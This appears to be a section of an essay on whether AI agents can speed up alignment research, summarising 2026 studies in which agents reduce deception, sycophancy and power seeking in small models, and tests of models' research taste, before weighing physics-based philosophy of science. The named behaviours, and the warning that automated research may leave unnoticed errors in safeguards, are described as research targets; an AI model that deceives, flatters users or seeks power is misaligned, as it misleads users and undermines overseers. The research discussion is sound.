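Faster AI progress leaves less time for slow agendas, but the same AI systems can do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures in small open models. These failures included deception and sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, and shared the scores.

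Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also submitted ideas for seven of the failures after working for up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods and their result is the best of about 150 attempts, while each person had one attempt. The difference in cost is still large, since an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors for training, and the researchers received $150.

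This weakens the old complaint that rivals take too much time and manpower, but the agents produced fewer real rivals than the number of attempts suggests. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods followed one basic approach, which was already dominant in the literature, and on power seeking, 95 per cent followed another. Chen and colleagues also ran two agents that could use only ideas another model judged sufficiently novel. In later audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Agents can therefore produce varied methods when required to, but they do not seem to do so by default.

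Using several different models may not help much. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had models choose between pairs of research directions based on 19 machine-learning papers. When the models disagreed with the papers' authors, they often agreed with one another. In Zollman's simulations, groups did badly when a misleading result reached everyone at once, and a preference shared by the models could have a similar effect.

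Chen and colleagues' agents could also tell whether they were succeeding, because each failure had benchmarks. People choosing between agendas seldom have a score to go by. In *TASTE* (2026), Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals, for 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. That is only about 55 pairs, and guessing would match about 46, give or take five. Similarly, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

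*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers that people later published. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. The paper interprets this as a sign that these were weak directions rather than overlooked opportunities. That may be right, but the experts were judging how likely the ideas were to succeed, and many geologists in 1925 would have given continental drift a low rating too. Finding out whether the experts were right would require trying some of the unusual proposals.

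Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks and refine what the agents find. That would make it easy to keep a troubled agenda going, or to test a rival, wherever a benchmark exists. It would have helped MIRI much less, because no benchmark could have measured whether an agent had found better foundations for AI. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), describe a worse possibility, in which automated research on hard-to-supervise tasks contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, and developers become confident in a safeguard that doesn't work. If ideas are easy to produce and good judgment is scarce, a field gains more from a new way to test its agendas than from more proposals.

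### Whether physics is a good guide

In *No One-Size-Fit-All Epistemic Strategy*, Shimi objects to taking advice from Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend at all, because they looked for a few simple rules to use everywhere and treated physics as typical of science. Physicists, for example, often guess that an unknown mathematical relationship will be simple, and they are usually right. The same guess would often fail for what happens inside a neural network or a society, so physics may have succeeded partly because its problems suited its methods.

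Shimi is unfair to two of the three, since Kuhn listed conditions that a field must meet before his advice applies, and Feyerabend insisted that every rule has limits. But the objection counts against some of their evidence. Uranus, Mercury and Brownian motion all have precise measurements, and nobody had a deadline for understanding them. The planets also stayed the same while astronomers argued, whereas alignment researchers study systems that companies replace every few months, so an agenda can become obsolete before anyone finds out whether it was right.

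The arguments that depend least on physics are therefore the safest to use. Duhem's problem arises wherever people need extra assumptions to test an idea, as Soares found. The advice to compare a method with a strong competitor also worked outside physics, for sparse autoencoders. The claim that a troubled idea may recover if people are patient is much less reliable in alignment, because the best examples of such recoveries took decades.
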